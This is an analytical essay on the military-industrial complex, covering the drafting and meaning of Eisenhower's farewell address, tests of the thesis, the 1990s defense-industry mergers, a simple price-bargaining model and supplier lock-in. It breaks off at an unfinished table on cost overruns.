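# The Military-Industrial Complex: How Defense Contractors Influence Policy, and What It Implies for AI Developers

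## The 1961 warning and the thesis that grew from it

The term military-industrial complex refers to a country's armed forces, the companies that arm them, and the officials and legislators tied to both, viewed as a single interest that influences public policy. US President Dwight D. Eisenhower made the term famous in a televised farewell address on 17 January 1961, three days before leaving office. The thesis behind it is that these groups share enough goals and hold enough combined power to shift policy away from what the country's defense requires. Writers have applied the thesis to the Soviet Union and other states, but it originated in the United States, as did nearly all the evidence for it. Writers have lately extended it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these companies now sell to the US military.

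People argue about the thesis far more often than they test it, partly because the phrase "military-industrial complex" covers several claims. Eisenhower's own claim was narrower than many of his later admirers think.

### What Eisenhower said

Eisenhower began by saying that the United States had no arms industry before the Second World War, and that civilian manufacturers could make weapons when needed. With the Cold War, the country could no longer improvise its defense in an emergency, so it had built a permanent arms industry "of vast proportions" and a military establishment that directly engaged three and a half million people. The country spent more on military security each year than the combined net income of all US corporations. Eisenhower said this combination of a large military and a large arms industry was new to the United States, and that its influence was felt in every city,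 statehouse and federal office.

Eisenhower warned about the military-industrial complex but did not want to dismantle it. In the *Transcript of President Dwight D. Eisenhowers Farewell Address* (1961), he grants the "imperative need for this development" before warning the government not to let the complex gain "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". Influence can be unsought because a town that depends on a missile plant will press its congressman to keep the plant open without any coordinated plan. Some influence is presumably warranted, since someone has to tell the government what an aircraft can do. Eisenhower described misplaced power as a lasting risk rather than something that had already happened, and his remedy was an "alert and knowledgeable citizenry".

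Eisenhower's second warning, which fewer people remember, was that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars. Research had become expensive, and the federal government paid for a growing share of it, so a government contract was becoming "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He also feared the reverse, that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". At his last press conference the next day, the only question about the address concerned this elite. In reply, he complained that magazines full of pictures of Titan and Atlas missiles taught readers that the country was engaged in nothing but weaponry.

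### How the text took shape

The speech took about twenty months to prepare, on and off. On 20 May 1959 the chief speechwriter, Malcolm Moos, wrote in a memo that the president hoped to give a ten-minute farewell before Congress. Hess, who served on the same three-man speechwriting staff, reprints the memo in *Eisenhower’s farewell addresses*. Arms makers were not yet among the subjects when Eisenhower wrote to his brother Milton five days later. The letter covered the economy, education, foreign affairs and the responsibilities of citizens, according to the summary in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower’s Early Plans for His Farewell Address*.

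Ralph Williams, a naval officer who wrote speeches with Moos, introduced the theme in a memo on 31 October 1960. He wrote that the United States now had a permanent "war-based industry", that generals were retiring early to take jobs in it, and that "merchants of death" must not come to dictate national policy. Moos was receptive. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 study of the presidency, traces his interest to the aerospace journals, full of arms companies' advertisements, that a naval attaché kept leaving in his office; to a former student who was studying retired officers in the defense industry; and to his own knowledge of what military money did in universities. When Eisenhower saw a draft in November, he told Moos, "I think you've got something here."

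Most of the drafts then sat for decades in a Minnesota boathouse belonging to the Moos family. The Los Angeles Times' *Papers shed new light on Eisenhower’s farewell address* reported that the Eisenhower Presidential Library opened them in 2010, adding 21 unknown drafts to the eight it already held. The library's finding aid, *Larson, Arthur and Malcolm C. Moos* (2010), lists early undated drafts and versions from 16, 21, 29 and 30 December and from January. Milton Eisenhower's handwriting is on one of the drafts of 30 December. He supplied a new opening, which turned a speech to Congress into a broadcast to the public, and added the line about an alert citizenry. In a later draft, Moos added "whether sought or unsought" to avoid implying that soldiers and manufacturers were trying to subvert American liberties.

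The origin of the phrase is less certain. Williams remembered starting with "war-based" and changing it to "military", while the archivist who processed the Moos papers found "military" in the first draft. Both can be right, since the October memo came before any draft. In *Fifty Years of the Military-Industrial Complex ... Drafting Ike's Farewell*, Schlesinger repeats a better-known story that one version read "military-industrial-congressional complex" until Eisenhower decided it would be rude to harangue his hosts. *Eisenhower for Our Time* reports no trace of this in the surviving drafts. Eisenhower did see Congress as part of the problem, though. In his memoirs he described how every community with a plant or a base presses its representatives to keep it at full strength, and how such forces override the judgment of responsible officials.

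### What historians dispute

Eisenhower's warning is puzzling because he had run the largest peacetime military in American history, on a budget only slightly below Korean War levels, and the nuclear stockpile had grown enormously during his presidency. It is also unclear why he waited until his last week in office to give it.

The historian James Ledbetter found four answers in the literature. Some writers think Eisenhower was a hypocrite who said such things to soothe audiences nervous about nuclear weapons. Others think he was sincere but constrained by advisers, Congress and Soviet intransigence. A third group believes he grew uneasy with nuclear deterrence over time, and a fourth believes he trusted himself to control the complex but not his successor, John F. Kennedy. *Eisenhower for Our Time* accepts none of these as a full explanation and emphasizes budget pressure. After the Soviet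 Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, claims of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor forced Eisenhower to approve larger budgets than he thought necessary. There is also some evidence that his worry began earlier. Harold Stassen, who served under Eisenhower, recalled a meeting in December 1954 at which the president told the military chiefs that they and industry must stay "balanced and apart". This is one man's later recollection, but it counts against the idea that Eisenhower became concerned only at the end of his presidency.

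The more important dispute for the thesis is over what danger Eisenhower meant. The History News Network's *What Is the Military-Industrial Complex?* argues that he worried mainly about the domestic order, fearing a larger federal state, higher taxes and power in fewer hands. He never argued that the complex had damaged American grand strategy, let alone that it started wars. Opponents of the Vietnam War read those claims into the speech a few years later. Anyone defending the larger claim needs a different authority, and one was readily available.

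### From a warning to a theory

Five years before the address, the Columbia University sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that decisions of national consequence had passed to the people at the top of the large corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch. Congress, he wrote, had sunk to "the middle levels of power". He also held that the United States now had a permanent war economy in private hands, and that its most important feature was a "coincidence of interests" between the needs of the generals and those of the corporations.

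Mills's elite is held together by shared background and experience rather than by a plot. Its members come from similar families and colleges, sit on the same boards, move between the three hierarchies and learn to take one another's point of view. They are often in tension and unite only on certain points and in crises. Mills thought the military had gained most, because politicians and businessmen had come to judge nearly everything by "military definitions of reality". Eisenhower trusted an informed public to keep the defense machinery in check, but Mills thought genuine public debate had already decayed too far for that.

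The account's main weakness is its evidence, much of which concerns who these people were and whom they knew. Mills conceded that nobody can infer the direction of policy merely from policymakers' careers and social origins. Showing influence requires identifying a decision that would have gone the other way without it.

Few people looked for such decisions. Steven Rosen (1973), who edited *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex*, complained that a computerized search of the *American Political Science Review* for 1956 to 1970 had found no references to the phrase "military-industrial complex". He usefully stated the theory as propositions, then summarized what he thought his contributors had found.

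| | The theory, in Rosen's summary | Rosen's reading of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Professional soldiers; managers and owners of arms firms; high officials whose careers depend on military spending; legislators whose districts benefit from it | Such a class exists, in the United States and the Soviet Union alike, but neither economy as a whole needs military spending |
| Aims | High military spending, readiness for war, and direction of security policy | Military spending is good for business; the Vietnam War was not |
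| Joint action | The members coordinate and support one another | They do, though civilians remain in charge of the soldiers |
| Strength | On defense, they outweigh any opposing coalition | They usually prevail, unless opponents are fully alerted and mobilized |
| Means | An exaggerated picture of foreign danger | Shared belief, more than crude lobbying; the believers are mostly sincere |

Rosen concluded that the theory had survived rather well, minus its conspiracies. Some of the findings cut deeper than that verdict allows.

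Legislators are one of the four core groups, yet members of Congress from defense-dependent districts were not significantly more hawkish than their colleagues. The clause about mobilized opponents is also too convenient, since a defender of the theory can explain any defeat by saying that the other side must have been mobilized. The evidence on war is weaker than it looks. The response of stock averages to de-escalation in Vietnam suggests that investors expected peace to raise profits for business in general, but it is little evidence about the firms that made the bombs. Rosen acknowledged that several of his contributors did not share his conclusion.

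In 1981, Gordon Adams proposed a more compact model, the "iron triangle" of Congress, the defense bureaucracy and the arms industry. Each has something the others want, and the three keep outsiders away from decisions and in time come to believe sincerely that their own interest is the public's. Salisbury (2024), in *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, objects that the model is too rigid. It leaves out universities, treats each corner as a single actor even though parts of a government often disagree, and cannot explain why academic institutions mattered so much in the 1980s, large arms companies in the 2000s and technology firms in the 2010s. These are fair points, but Salisbury also takes the waste and the gaps in military capability as signs that nobody planned the system. That is less convincing, because waste is good evidence against a plan to defend the country efficiently, but a plan to make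 money could produce plenty of it.

### Two versions and three rivals

Separating a weak version of the thesis from a strong one clears up much of the confusion. In the weak version, contractors influence which weapons the government buys, from whom, and on what terms. In the strong version, contractors and their allies drive total military spending, national strategy, or the decision to go to war.

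Evidence for the weak version, however plentiful, does not establish the strong one. If a senator saves an aircraft line that the Air Force wanted to close, and the Air Force pays for it by buying fewer trucks, the contractor has won but the defense budget is unchanged. The strong version also fits poorly with the period between fiscal years 1958 and 1966, when, as the History News Network points out, military spending fell as a share of national output. This is not decisive, since the share can fall because the economy is growing, and somebody may have heeded the warning, but one would not expect it from a complex that always gets its way.

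Three other explanations compete with the thesis, and each can account for a good deal of what its supporters cite.

- **Foreign threats.** Governments buy weapons because other governments are dangerous. If this is right, spending should follow what adversaries do, whether or not American factories are short of work. The difficulty is that officials act on their perception of a threat, and contractors may have had a hand in the perception.
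- **Competition among the armed services.** The Army, Navy and Air Force each want missions and money, and would want them if no private company made a profit. Eisenhower's memoirs describe services that were "rarely satisfied" with their budgets. This explanation predicts duplicate programs and fights over shares that follow the lines between services rather than between firms.
- **Ordinary special-interest politics.** *The Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper in public choice economics, which studies politics with the tools of economics, notes that contractors collect concentrated benefits while the costs spread thinly over the public. Few taxpayers will fight over their portion of one missile. The same reasoning covers farm subsidies.

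The last of these is hard to distinguish from the weak version, and perhaps there is no need to. If contractors win contracts the way sugar growers win tariffs, the weak version is true and rather unremarkable. Defense would be special if contractors had an advantage that sugar growers lack, such as secrecy or the ability to say that the nation's survival is at stake.

### From requirement to contract

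Following a weapon through the system shows where influence could enter. First, a military service writes a requirement, which states what it cannot do now and what a new system would have to achieve. Senior Pentagon officials weigh this against the other services' needs. The service then fits the expected cost into a spending plan that runs several years ahead. The secretary of defense settles the competing claims, and the president sends Congress a budget request.

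Congress acts on the request twice. The armed services committees write an authorization act, which approves programs and attaches conditions, and the appropriations committees write the bill that provides the money. At either stage, legislators can add aircraft to the request or remove them. Once funds are available, a program office in the Pentagon invites bids, or negotiates with a single company if it thinks no other can do the work. The chosen company becomes the prime contractor, or prime, which deals directly with the government and manages the subcontractors. Under a fixed-price contract, the company bears any cost overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the company's allowed costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers bear most of any overrun. Development usually comes first under one contract, and production follows under another.

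The real process is less orderly than this sketch. Companies do research long before a requirement is final, so they can help shape what a service thinks it needs, and Congress revisits most programs every year. Rosen saw the move from development to production as the critical moment. He concluded that projects tend to make this move without resistance, especially when a major production line is idle and the company needs a new contract to fill it, in which case any plausible strategic reason is enough.

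One can check that claim by looking at when production decisions occur. If they cluster around idle factories, the contractors' needs partly explain them, whereas a cluster around new Soviet or Chinese weapons would favor the threat explanation. Even clear evidence for the contractors' role would mostly support the weak version of the thesis. The strong version requires earlier influence, over the size of the president's request and the strategy that determines the requirements.

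### The scale of contracting

The sums are large on any version. Hartung and Semler (2025), in *Profits of War*, count $2.4 trillion in Pentagon contracts with private firms from 2020 to 2024, in constant 2025 dollars. That is about 54% of the department's discretionary spending, the part of its budget that Congress approves each year. Five companies received $771 billion, or roughly a third of the contract money:

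| Company | Pentagon contracts, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $313 billion |
| RTX (formerly Raytheon) | $145 billion |
| General Dynamics | $116 billion |
| Boeing | $115 billion |
| Northrop Grumman | $81 billion |

Hartung and Semler are critics of the industry and blame its political power for much of the spending. Their report's figures, which come from government contract and budget data, are more useful than that accusation because they also show how little the industry's size proves about its influence. Contract awards generally rise and fall with the Pentagon's budget. The strong version of the thesis predicts this, but so does every rival explanation, since a government that buys more weapons for good reasons will also pay their makers more.

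Contractors' share of the Pentagon budget averaged 41% in the 1990s, 52% in the 2000s, 53% in the 2010s and 54% in 2020–2024. The big shift toward private firms therefore came around the turn of the century, and contractors' later gains have come mainly from growth in the budget itself. Pentagon discretionary spending rose from $507 billion in 2000 to $843 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation. A law of July 2025 added $156 billion in military funding, which brought that year's total, including nuclear weapons work outside the Pentagon, to $1.06 trillion. Hartung and Semler estimate that contractors will receive more than half a trillion dollars of that total if they take their usual share.

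The list of recipients may soon change. By mid-2025, SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril, technology companies that sell launches, software and drones to the military, had won commitments worth tens of billions of dollars. Most of that money had yet to reach them, and none of the three ranked among the top contractors as of 2024.

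## How mergers changed bargaining between the Pentagon and its suppliers

The Pentagon's five largest contractors are mostly the product of mergers in the 1990s. The Pentagon encouraged those mergers, so it helped create the powerful sellers it now bargains with. There is surprisingly little evidence that the mergers raised the prices taxpayers pay.

### The 1993 dinner

In 1993 Les Aspin, President Bill Clinton's first secretary of defense, invited the heads of 20 to 25 arms companies to dinner at the Pentagon without telling them why. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, recalled in WBUR's radio program *The last supper* (2023) that he sat next to Aspin and asked the reason. Aspin told him that he would find out in a few minutes and probably would not like it. After the meal Aspin's deputy, William Perry, showed a chart listing sixteen categories of military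 equipment and the number of suppliers the Pentagon thought it could afford in each. The number was two in six categories and one in seven others. The dinner became known as the last supper, after Augustine called it that to a reporter the next day.

After the Cold War, the defense budget was falling and the government was paying the overheads of half-empty factories. An internal Pentagon study that year concluded that the country needed two fighter makers, where it had five, and one bomber maker, where it had three, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998). Perry declined to choose which companies would survive. He later said that the Pentagon expected companies to fail and would "stand by and watch it happen".

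The Pentagon helped companies merge. It repaid some of their restructuring costs, a policy that critics called "payoffs for layoffs", and it helped them with the antitrust authorities. When those authorities raised objections to Martin Marietta's purchase of General Electric's aerospace division, Augustine told Perry that if he wanted the industry to consolidate, he had better get his colleagues in government to go along with it.

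The largest deals came within five years. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments. Augustine, who went on to run Lockheed Martin, estimates that the company absorbed about 17 organizations and that the aerospace industry lost 40% of its employees in three years.

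In *The Myths of the Last Supper*, Mullins (2025) argues that the defense industry would have consolidated even without the dinner, which people who write about defense procurement often blame. Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of defense, cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell by two-thirds between 1982 and 1987, when the defense budget was mostly growing. American manufacturing was losing ground to foreign competitors, and military orders could not make up the difference. In 1992, the previous administration's acquisition chief had already given executives much the same message as Perry. Mullins also cites the economists Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield, who concluded that consolidation would have happened with or without the Pentagon's approval. They built on earlier research that found defense mergers followed mergers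 in the wider economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending.

The Pentagon's own report, *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), gives more weight to budgets. It cites a study in which defense mergers averaged $10–11 billion a year while military spending was falling, and $4.5 billion a year during the growth after 2001. Defense budgets shrank in the 1990s during a general merger boom, so the two causes are hard to separate. Mullins is probably right that many of these companies would have merged anyway, but she accepts that official encouragement may have sped up the mergers and helped some escape antitrust challenges they deserved. This matters for bargaining because the Pentagon's position depends less on how many companies disappear than on whether each weapon still has a second supplier.

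This episode is hard to explain under the strong version of the military-industrial complex thesis. In 1998, the Pentagon's director of procurement spoke of a 60% drop in the budget, which the industry had failed to prevent. Spending fell after the main adversary disappeared, as the threat explanation predicts.

*Pentagon Acknowledges Problem of Contractor Mergers*, a 2015 article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says that Augustine had pushed for the legislation on restructuring costs. Lockheed Martin then laid off 19,000 people and collected more than $400 million from the government toward the cost of its merger. In total, the mergers of the period cost taxpayers more than $850 million.

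### Counting the survivors

Accounts of the merger wave agree that it reduced the number of major defense suppliers, but they differ on the details. The usual summary, which the Department of Defense repeats, is that 51 prime contractors became five. The department dates the change to the 1990s, and its five are the companies that lead the contract list today. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the same totals in 1998, but it started from 1984, included major subcontractors among the 51, and listed Litton instead of General Dynamics among the five. The department cites a 2002 government commission as its source, but according to the trade publication AIN (2008), that commission reported more than 70 suppliers in 1980. The figure of 51 is therefore too uncertain to use in calculations.

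Counts by type of weapon are more useful, since the Pentagon cannot buy a destroyer from a missile company. The department's report gives the number of US contractors in ten categories:

| Weapon type | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
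| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The columns add up to 62 suppliers in 1990, 31 in 1998 and 25 in 2020, counting a company once for each category it works in. Most of the decline happened between 1990 and 1998. Surface ships are the main exception, since the number of builders fell from five to two after 1998.

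*What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022), a post on the procurement blog Acquisition Talk, objects that the table overlooks newcomers. The word "expendable" excludes SpaceX, whose rockets are reusable, and drone makers such as General Atomics and Kratos could plausibly compete to build aircraft. The point about rockets is good, and it makes the launch figures nearly worthless as a description of 2020. The point about aircraft is weaker, because a company that might build a fighter one day is little help to an official who needs a price this year.

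Another common measure of competition is the share of contracts that attract at least two bidders. The department puts this at 50–60% of contract dollars but about 90% of contract actions, because the big contracts are the ones with a single bidder. For major weapon systems and electronics, the share has historically been 15–40% of dollars. Acquisition Talk argues that such figures are a poor guide to competition, whether they are high or low. A buyer who is free to go elsewhere can negotiate with one company and still get a good price, while an open contest achieves little if the paperwork is so slow and expensive that only established contractors can afford to enter. This seems right, and it is a reason to look at what each side could do if negotiations failed.

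Newer companies such as SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril have so far done little to reduce the largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract dollars. The top five received 21.7% in 1990, 31.3% in 2000, 23.8% in 2010 and 30.2% in 2016, according to *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020). Hartung and Semler's figures imply about 32% for 2020–2024. Their totals may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but they show no sign that newcomers are displacing the largest contractors.

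### Two mergers that regulators stopped

On 2 July 1997, Joel Klein, the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government would do what it took to preserve competition in defense. The next day, Lockheed Martin announced it would buy Northrop Grumman for $11 billion.

The combined company would have received 28% of the Pentagon's procurement and research budgets. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials worried more about vertical integration than about size. A vertically integrated company makes both an aircraft and the electronics inside it, so it can choose its own radar-jamming equipment every time. Independent suppliers then run out of work, and the in-house division has no rival to keep its prices down or its engineers busy. Augustine himself had warned about this in a 1996 speech. The government asked Lockheed Martin to sell some of its electronics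 businesses, Lockheed Martin refused, and the Justice Department went to court. The companies abandoned the deal in July 1998. Years later, Augustine complained that nobody had told the industry that the policy had changed.

Lockheed Martin's attempt to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket motors, raised a similar problem. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* recounts that the Federal Trade Commission sued to block the purchase on antitrust grounds, and the companies canceled it in February 2022. POGO's 2019 article *The Incredibly Shrinking Defense Industry* quotes a government finding that only two domestic companies supplied the solid rocket motors in most US missiles. Northrop Grumman had recently bought one of them, Orbital ATK. If Lockheed Martin had bought the other, Aerojet Rocketdyne, Raytheon would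 have had to get its American-made motors from a competitor.

Regulators allowed many mergers between these two cases. When Lockheed Martin bought the helicopter maker Sikorsky in 2015, the Justice Department saw no antitrust case because the two companies overlapped so little. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, was still unhappy, and said that large contractors "are not hesitant to use this power for corporate advantage". Lockheed Martin answered that there was no evidence that bigger defense companies reduce competition or hold back innovation. Breaking Defense's *Perry Warns Against Industry Consolidation; Wary Of French Response to ISIL* (2015) reported that Perry, long out of office by then, told reporters the mergers had led to "less effective competition" but had brought overhead costs down as he had hoped. If he was right on both points, the mergers pushed prices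 up by weakening competition and down by reducing overhead.

### A simple model of the bargain

Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony. The market for American nuclear submarines is one, and the market for fighter aircraft comes close, since foreign sales need the US government's permission. When one buyer faces one or two sellers, negotiation sets the price rather than supply and demand. The result depends heavily on each side's outside option, meaning what it gets if they reach no deal.

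Suppose a weapon is worth *v* to the Pentagon and costs the company *c* to make. A deal then creates a gain of *v* − *c* for the two sides together. If talks fail, the Pentagon gets *g* from its best alternative and the company gets *s* from its own. Neither will accept less than that, so they are really bargaining over what remains, *v* − *c* − *g* − *s*. If they split this equally, the company receives its cost, its outside option and half the remainder:

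price = *c* + *s* + ½(*v* − *c* − *g* − *s*)

Let the weapon be worth 100 and cost 60. The price then varies a great deal with the outside options:

| Situation | *g* | *s* | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival could supply the weapon | 30 | 0 | 65 |
| No rival exists | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| No rival, and the company has good commercial customers | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| No rival, but the Pentagon can punish a refusal | 0 | −20 | 70 |

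The 30 in the top row could come from a rival that offers an equally good weapon for 70. If that rival disappears, the price rises from 65 to 80, even though the weapon and its cost are the same. A company with commercial customers can hold out for more, because its engineers could earn it a profit of 20 elsewhere. A company that expects to lose 20 in future orders as punishment for refusing will settle for less.

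The formula simplifies to half of (*v* + *c* + *s* − *g*), so a merger raises the price by fifty cents for every dollar it takes from the Pentagon's outside option and lowers it by fifty cents for every dollar it saves the company in costs. In the example, a merger that removes the rival would have to cut the cost of the weapon from 60 to 30 to keep the price at 65, which is a large saving to get from shared overheads. Augustine claimed that the merger that formed Lockheed Martin saved $1.8 billion a year. However, POGO reports that congressional auditors found the savings from some mergers to be 85% lower than estimated.

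Among other simplifications, the model assumes that both sides know *v* and *c*. In practice, a company usually knows its costs better than the Pentagon does, and the value of a weapon depends on how dangerous officials believe the enemy to be. The equal split is also arbitrary, since a more patient negotiator may get more than half. These complications should not change the directions of the effects, but they could change their sizes.

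The companies' outside options have changed too. In the 1950s, firms such as Ford, General Motors and General Electric ran defense divisions alongside much larger commercial businesses, and could have survived without Pentagon contracts. Mullins describes how this independence declined. The military's share of US aircraft output rose from 43% in 1977 to 66% in 1985, by which time it also accounted for 93% of work in shipyards. The US government now provides about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue, according to Carril and Duggan. So both the Pentagon and many of its suppliers lost alternatives over these decades. In the model, these two changes push the price in opposite directions, so the net effect has to be measured from data.

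The Pentagon's threats to punish a company work only if the company believes them. A threat to cut off the only firm that makes aircraft carriers is hard to believe, because the Navy would have no one else to build them. POGO calls such contractors "too big to debar" (debarment is a formal ban on government contracts). A merger that removes a company's last rival therefore makes it harder for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere and makes its threats less credible.

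### What the mergers did to contracts

The best evidence on these questions comes from the economists Carril and Duggan, who examined nearly every unclassified Pentagon contract worth at least $25,000 from fiscal years 1985 to 2001. They sorted the 4.3 million contract actions in their data into 97 categories of goods and services.

Carril and Duggan used the companies' market shares from before the four big mergers, rather than just comparing concentrated categories with competitive ones. Such a comparison could mislead, because a company that invents a better radar will win more of the market and may also win contracts without competition, and in that case concentration would not be the reason it faced no competition. Concentration is measured as the sum of the squared market shares in a category, so a monopoly scores 1. Two firms with 10% each contribute 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 as separate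 companies and 0.04 as one, so their merger adds 0.02.

The same merger can raise concentration more in some product categories than in others. In weapons (excluding missiles), Martin Marietta had 20.7% of sales and Lockheed had almost nothing, so combining them changed little. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 21.6% and Martin Marietta 4.9%, which gives a predicted increase in concentration of about 0.02. Carril and Duggan examined whether contracts changed more in categories where pre-merger market shares predicted a larger increase. Concentration rose at least as much as predicted, so rivals evidently did not quickly replace the missing competitor.

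The study found that mergers had clear effects on how the Pentagon bought things. A merger between two firms that each had 10% of a market raised the share of spending awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It also moved about 5 percentage points of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, a large shift given that only 15% of spending was cost-plus on average.

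Carril and Duggan used the failed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to test whether companies merge where they already expect competition to weaken. If they do, competition should have fallen in the categories that deal would have affected, even though it never happened, but competition did not fall there. Carril and Duggan also reran the analysis with randomly invented mergers. About 4% of these produced a result as strong as the real one for competition, and about 8% did so for the use of cost-plus contracts. The cost-plus finding is therefore less certain, and it also weakened when they allowed goods, services and research to follow separate trends.

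These estimates compare some categories with others, so they do not show that competition declined overall. The share of contract actions that followed a competition rose from 70.5% in 1990 to 77.4% in 2000.

Next they looked for evidence that mergers raised costs and found none. Because the contract data lack quantities and unit prices, they used three indirect tests. First, spending fell, if anything, in the categories where mergers raised concentration. Second, officials modified and terminated contracts less often in those categories. Third, they followed 194 major weapons programs, 118 of them run by merging companies. After a merger, total program costs rose by 1–2% relative to the other programs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and annual cost growth was slightly lower.

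The study found no statistically significant increase in program costs, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 13%. This makes it unlikely that the mergers caused prices to soar, but it doesn't rule out a 13% rise, which would be a very large sum on programs of this size.

### Did the government's buying power hold prices down?

Carril and Duggan think the Pentagon's position as the main or only customer stopped the merged companies from charging more. A contractor that overcharges risks losing future orders, and it has few other customers. This is their preferred explanation, but they did not test it against the alternatives.

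The Pentagon was already the dominant buyer before the mergers. In the model above, if it could always punish a refusal by 20, the price would be 55 with a rival and 70 without one. Buying power lowers both prices, but the merger still raises the price by 15. Buying power can therefore explain why costs did not change only if it grew as rivals disappeared. That could have happened, since a larger and more specialized company has more future business to lose, but the claim needs separate evidence.

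Many of the companies that merged were probably not each other's closest rivals, which may be a better explanation. The average category in the data had about 16 firms with more than 1% of sales, so a merger between two of them would not necessarily leave the Pentagon short of alternatives. Concern about market power is strongest for products such as submarines and strategic missiles, but broad categories such as "guided missiles" make these cases hard to see in the data. Cost savings from the mergers may also have helped.

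The period of the study limits what it can show. Until the late 1990s, budgets were falling and contractors were desperate for work, which put the Pentagon in an especially strong bargaining position. The last two big mergers took effect in 1997, leaving only four years of data after them. New weapons took 10 to 20 years to reach the field at the time, so the Pentagon had signed the main contracts for most programs in the sample when there were still more bidders. If the mergers raised the price of the next generation of weapons, the increase would appear after 2001, when budgets were growing quickly.

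The results also cover only part of what the Pentagon buys. Carril and Duggan could not measure quality. They mention that a contractor facing less competition might keep its price but cut back on testing, so the government would pay the same for less. Their cost figures would not necessarily show delays either. Fewer contract modifications could mean that projects ran more smoothly or that officials had stopped asking for corrections.

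The shift toward cost-plus contracts may reflect suppliers' greater bargaining power. Under such a contract, a company can accept an unchanged price and still be better off, because taxpayers carry most of the risk. Carril and Duggan allow for this explanation, but they also point out that an auction achieves little when few companies can bid, so a sensible official might prefer to negotiate. They cannot tell from their data whether the shift came from stronger sellers or from a buyer adapting to a smaller market.

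Later evidence on prices is suggestive at best. In a 2019 review of 82 major programs, congressional auditors found that the Pentagon had awarded 67% of 183 major contracts without competition, and that the average cost of a weapon system had risen 13% since 2008, after inflation. POGO links the rise in cost to the lack of competition. But weapons also became more complicated over that decade, which may account for some of the increase, and the auditors' figures are not broken down by whether a program had lost a bidder.

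Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their space launch businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, which had a monopoly on launching military satellites until the Air Force certified SpaceX in 2015. POGO put the lowest reported price of a United Launch Alliance flight at $164 million and SpaceX's standard price at $61.2 million. The standard price excludes the extra requirements of military launches, so the true gap was probably smaller. Even so, a difference that large suggests that the Pentagon had paid much more because it had no other supplier. SpaceX also had commercial customers, which in the model ought to make it a tougher negotiator, but its lower costs evidently mattered more.

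Profits would be more revealing than prices. If a merger cuts a company's costs but its prices stay the same, the company keeps the savings, and a study of prices alone will show no harm to the buyer. Carril and Duggan did not measure profits. In 2019 POGO described the profits of big defense contractors as "juicy" but gave no figures. Augustine had promised that most of the $1.8 billion a year in savings would reach the government through lower overheads and lower bids. If the savings were anywhere near that large, flat program costs would mean that much of the money never reached the government.

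## Why it is costly to replace a supplier once a weapon is under contract

The Pentagon can lose a second bidder through a merger, but it also tends to lose one when it signs a large development contract, because after a few years the winner is often the only company that can build the weapon or keep it working. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that the buyer stays with its supplier because switching would cost too much. Lock-in can give a contractor power over prices and schedules without any lobbying, even if the contractor has no influence over how much the country spends on defense.

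### How the winner becomes the only choice

Suppose two companies compete to develop a missile. Both expect the winner to receive the production contract as well, followed by decades of repair work, so both have a reason to bid low on development. Once the Pentagon chooses, the loser moves its engineers to other projects. The military then changes its requirements, perhaps because part of the design doesn't work, and has to negotiate the price of each change with the winner alone. Meanwhile, the winner builds the tooling, trains a workforce and accumulates the drawings. A newcomer would have to repeat much of that and then put its own missile through the same tests.

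Money already spent also favors the winner, even if officials reason correctly. For example, suppose the chosen missile was expected to cost 100 in total and the rejected one 105. After spending 40, the Pentagon learns that finishing will cost another 100 rather than 60. It would have picked the other missile had it foreseen a total of 140. But switching now would cost 105 and finishing will cost only 100, so the Pentagon should continue. A contractor can therefore go far over its original estimate before cancellation makes sense.

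In the bargaining model above, a weapon worth 100 that cost 60 to make sold for 65 if a rival could supply it for 70, and for 80 if there was no rival. If switching to the rival after the contract is signed adds 20 in redesign, tooling and testing, the Pentagon's outside option falls from 30 to 10, and the price rises from 65 to 75. Once switching costs 30 or more, the price is 80, the same as with no rival.

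Companies can anticipate lock-in when they bid. If winning brings an extra 15 in production, competing bidders should be willing to give up 15 to win. They would offer 50 worth of development work for 35 and later charge 80 for production. The Pentagon would pay 115 in total, the same as without lock-in (50 + 65). On this reasoning, lock-in shifts 15 of the payment from development to production without raising the total.

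The reasoning fails if there is only one bidder, who has no need to offer a discount. It also fails if the development contract is cost-plus, because the government then repays the company's actual costs, so a low bid is only a low estimate. A low estimate still helps the company, since it makes the program look affordable when Congress could most easily refuse it.

### Who pays for an overrun

Suppose the two sides estimate that a job will cost 100 and agree on a profit of 10. They can write this as a fixed price of 110 or as a cost-plus contract with a fee of 10:

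| Actual cost | Fixed price: government pays | Fixed price: company's profit | Cost-plus: government pays | Cost-plus: company's profit |
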